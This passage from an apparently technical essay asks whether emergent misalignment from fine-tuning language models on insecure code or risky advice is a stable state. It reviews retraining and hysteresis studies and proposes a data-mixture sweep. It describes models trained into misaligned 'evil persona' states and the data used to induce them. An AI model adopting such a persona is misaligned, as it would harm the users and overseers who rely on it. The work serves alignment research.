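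The penalty used to train a narrowly misaligned model changes the loss landscape, so the narrow solution may not be stable without it. One test is to remove the penalty and continue training. If the model stayed narrowly misaligned, it would be in a second stable state. If it drifted towards general misalignment, the penalty would have been all that kept it narrow. Robustness to weight changes can't replace this test, because a loss that hardly rises when the weights move has low curvature, which under gradient flow means slow recovery.

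Zhang and colleagues searched for another minimum by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one was better aligned without a higher training loss. The largest gap in alignment shrank as they evaluated more answers, as would be expected if the differences were due to chance. The search covered only one side of a possible fold, because every run started from the same aligned model and used only bad data.

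*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that an "evil persona" is a second basin of attraction, partly because models that enter it during a conversation are hard to steer back. But only the text and the model's activity change during a conversation, so that difficulty is evidence about a different dynamical system from training, which changes the weights.

The best-known evidence against a second state is how easily the change reverses. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. They suggest that data from another domain mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour without undoing the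 original training.

Easy reversal does not rule out a fold, because the new data change the control parameter, the share of bad data. The grazed pasture with K = 10 has two stable states only at grazing rates between about 1.79 and 2.60. If a manager removes every animal from a collapsed pasture, the vegetation grows back, because the sparse state does not exist without grazing. Switching from 100% bad data to none is a similar change. The model's recovery shows that the misaligned state is not stable on good data, but a fold would make both states stable only on some mixture of good and bad data.

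The training data do not fully determine how fine-tuning changes a model's disposition. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned models were trained again on 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned them, but this time to match an aligned model's word probabilities. Their misalignment fell to nearly zero.

Rao and colleagues came closest to a direct test of hysteresis. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad, then good, then bad financial advice, and also in the order good, bad, good. When they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers, the realigned model could become misaligned again. Their initial result had looked like extreme hysteresis, because 40 good examples realigned the model and it stayed aligned when the bad advice returned, but in that experiment the good answers were much longer than the bad ones.

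Huang and colleagues found that models realign faster if they have been aligned before, including in experiments on emergent misalignment. This shows that the weights retain a trace of earlier training, but a model can retain such a trace without having a second stable state.

### Sweeping the share of bad data

A decisive test would raise the share of bad data in small steps from 0% to 100% and then lower it again. Each stage would start from the weights of the previous one and continue until both the loss and the misalignment stopped changing. At every stage, the researcher would also copy the model, push its weights slightly along the known direction for misalignment, resume training on the same mixture and time the return. The four explanations predict different results:

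| Explanation | Misalignment on the way up and down | After a small push from the aligned state |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | Differs over a range of shares | Returns, more slowly near the jump |
| Transcritical or supercritical pitchfork | Same, growing from a threshold | Below the threshold, returns more slowly as it nears |
| Steady gain seen through a cut-off | Same, with no threshold in a continuous measure | Returns without marked slowing |
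| Saddle escape | Same, after enough training | Moves further away from the start |

If batch noise pushes the model from one state to the other before it reaches the fold, the jump can happen with little slowing beforehand, as in a first-order transition in a deeper linear network.

A version of this test that takes less compute uses only one mixture. A researcher could train an aligned model and a misaligned one on the same data, for example with 25% bad health advice, and see whether they converge. If they do, there is no sign of a fold at that share. If they remain apart, the researcher would have to push each model slightly. With further training, a model in a stable state would return to it, whereas a model would stay where the push left it if the training data didn't affect its answers to unrelated questions.

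Two existing studies have done parts of this. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data, but they trained a separate model on each mixture and did not lower the share again once a model was misaligned. Rao and colleagues switched training back and forth, but only between purely good and purely bad data. Neither study measured how long a model takes to recover from a small disturbance.

A sweep would need answers of equal length, a continuous measure of misalignment, and questions both close to and far from the training domain. It would also have to cover more than small adapters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code and found that 3.4% of answers were misaligned with a rank-32 adapter, but only 0.3% when they trained all the weights.
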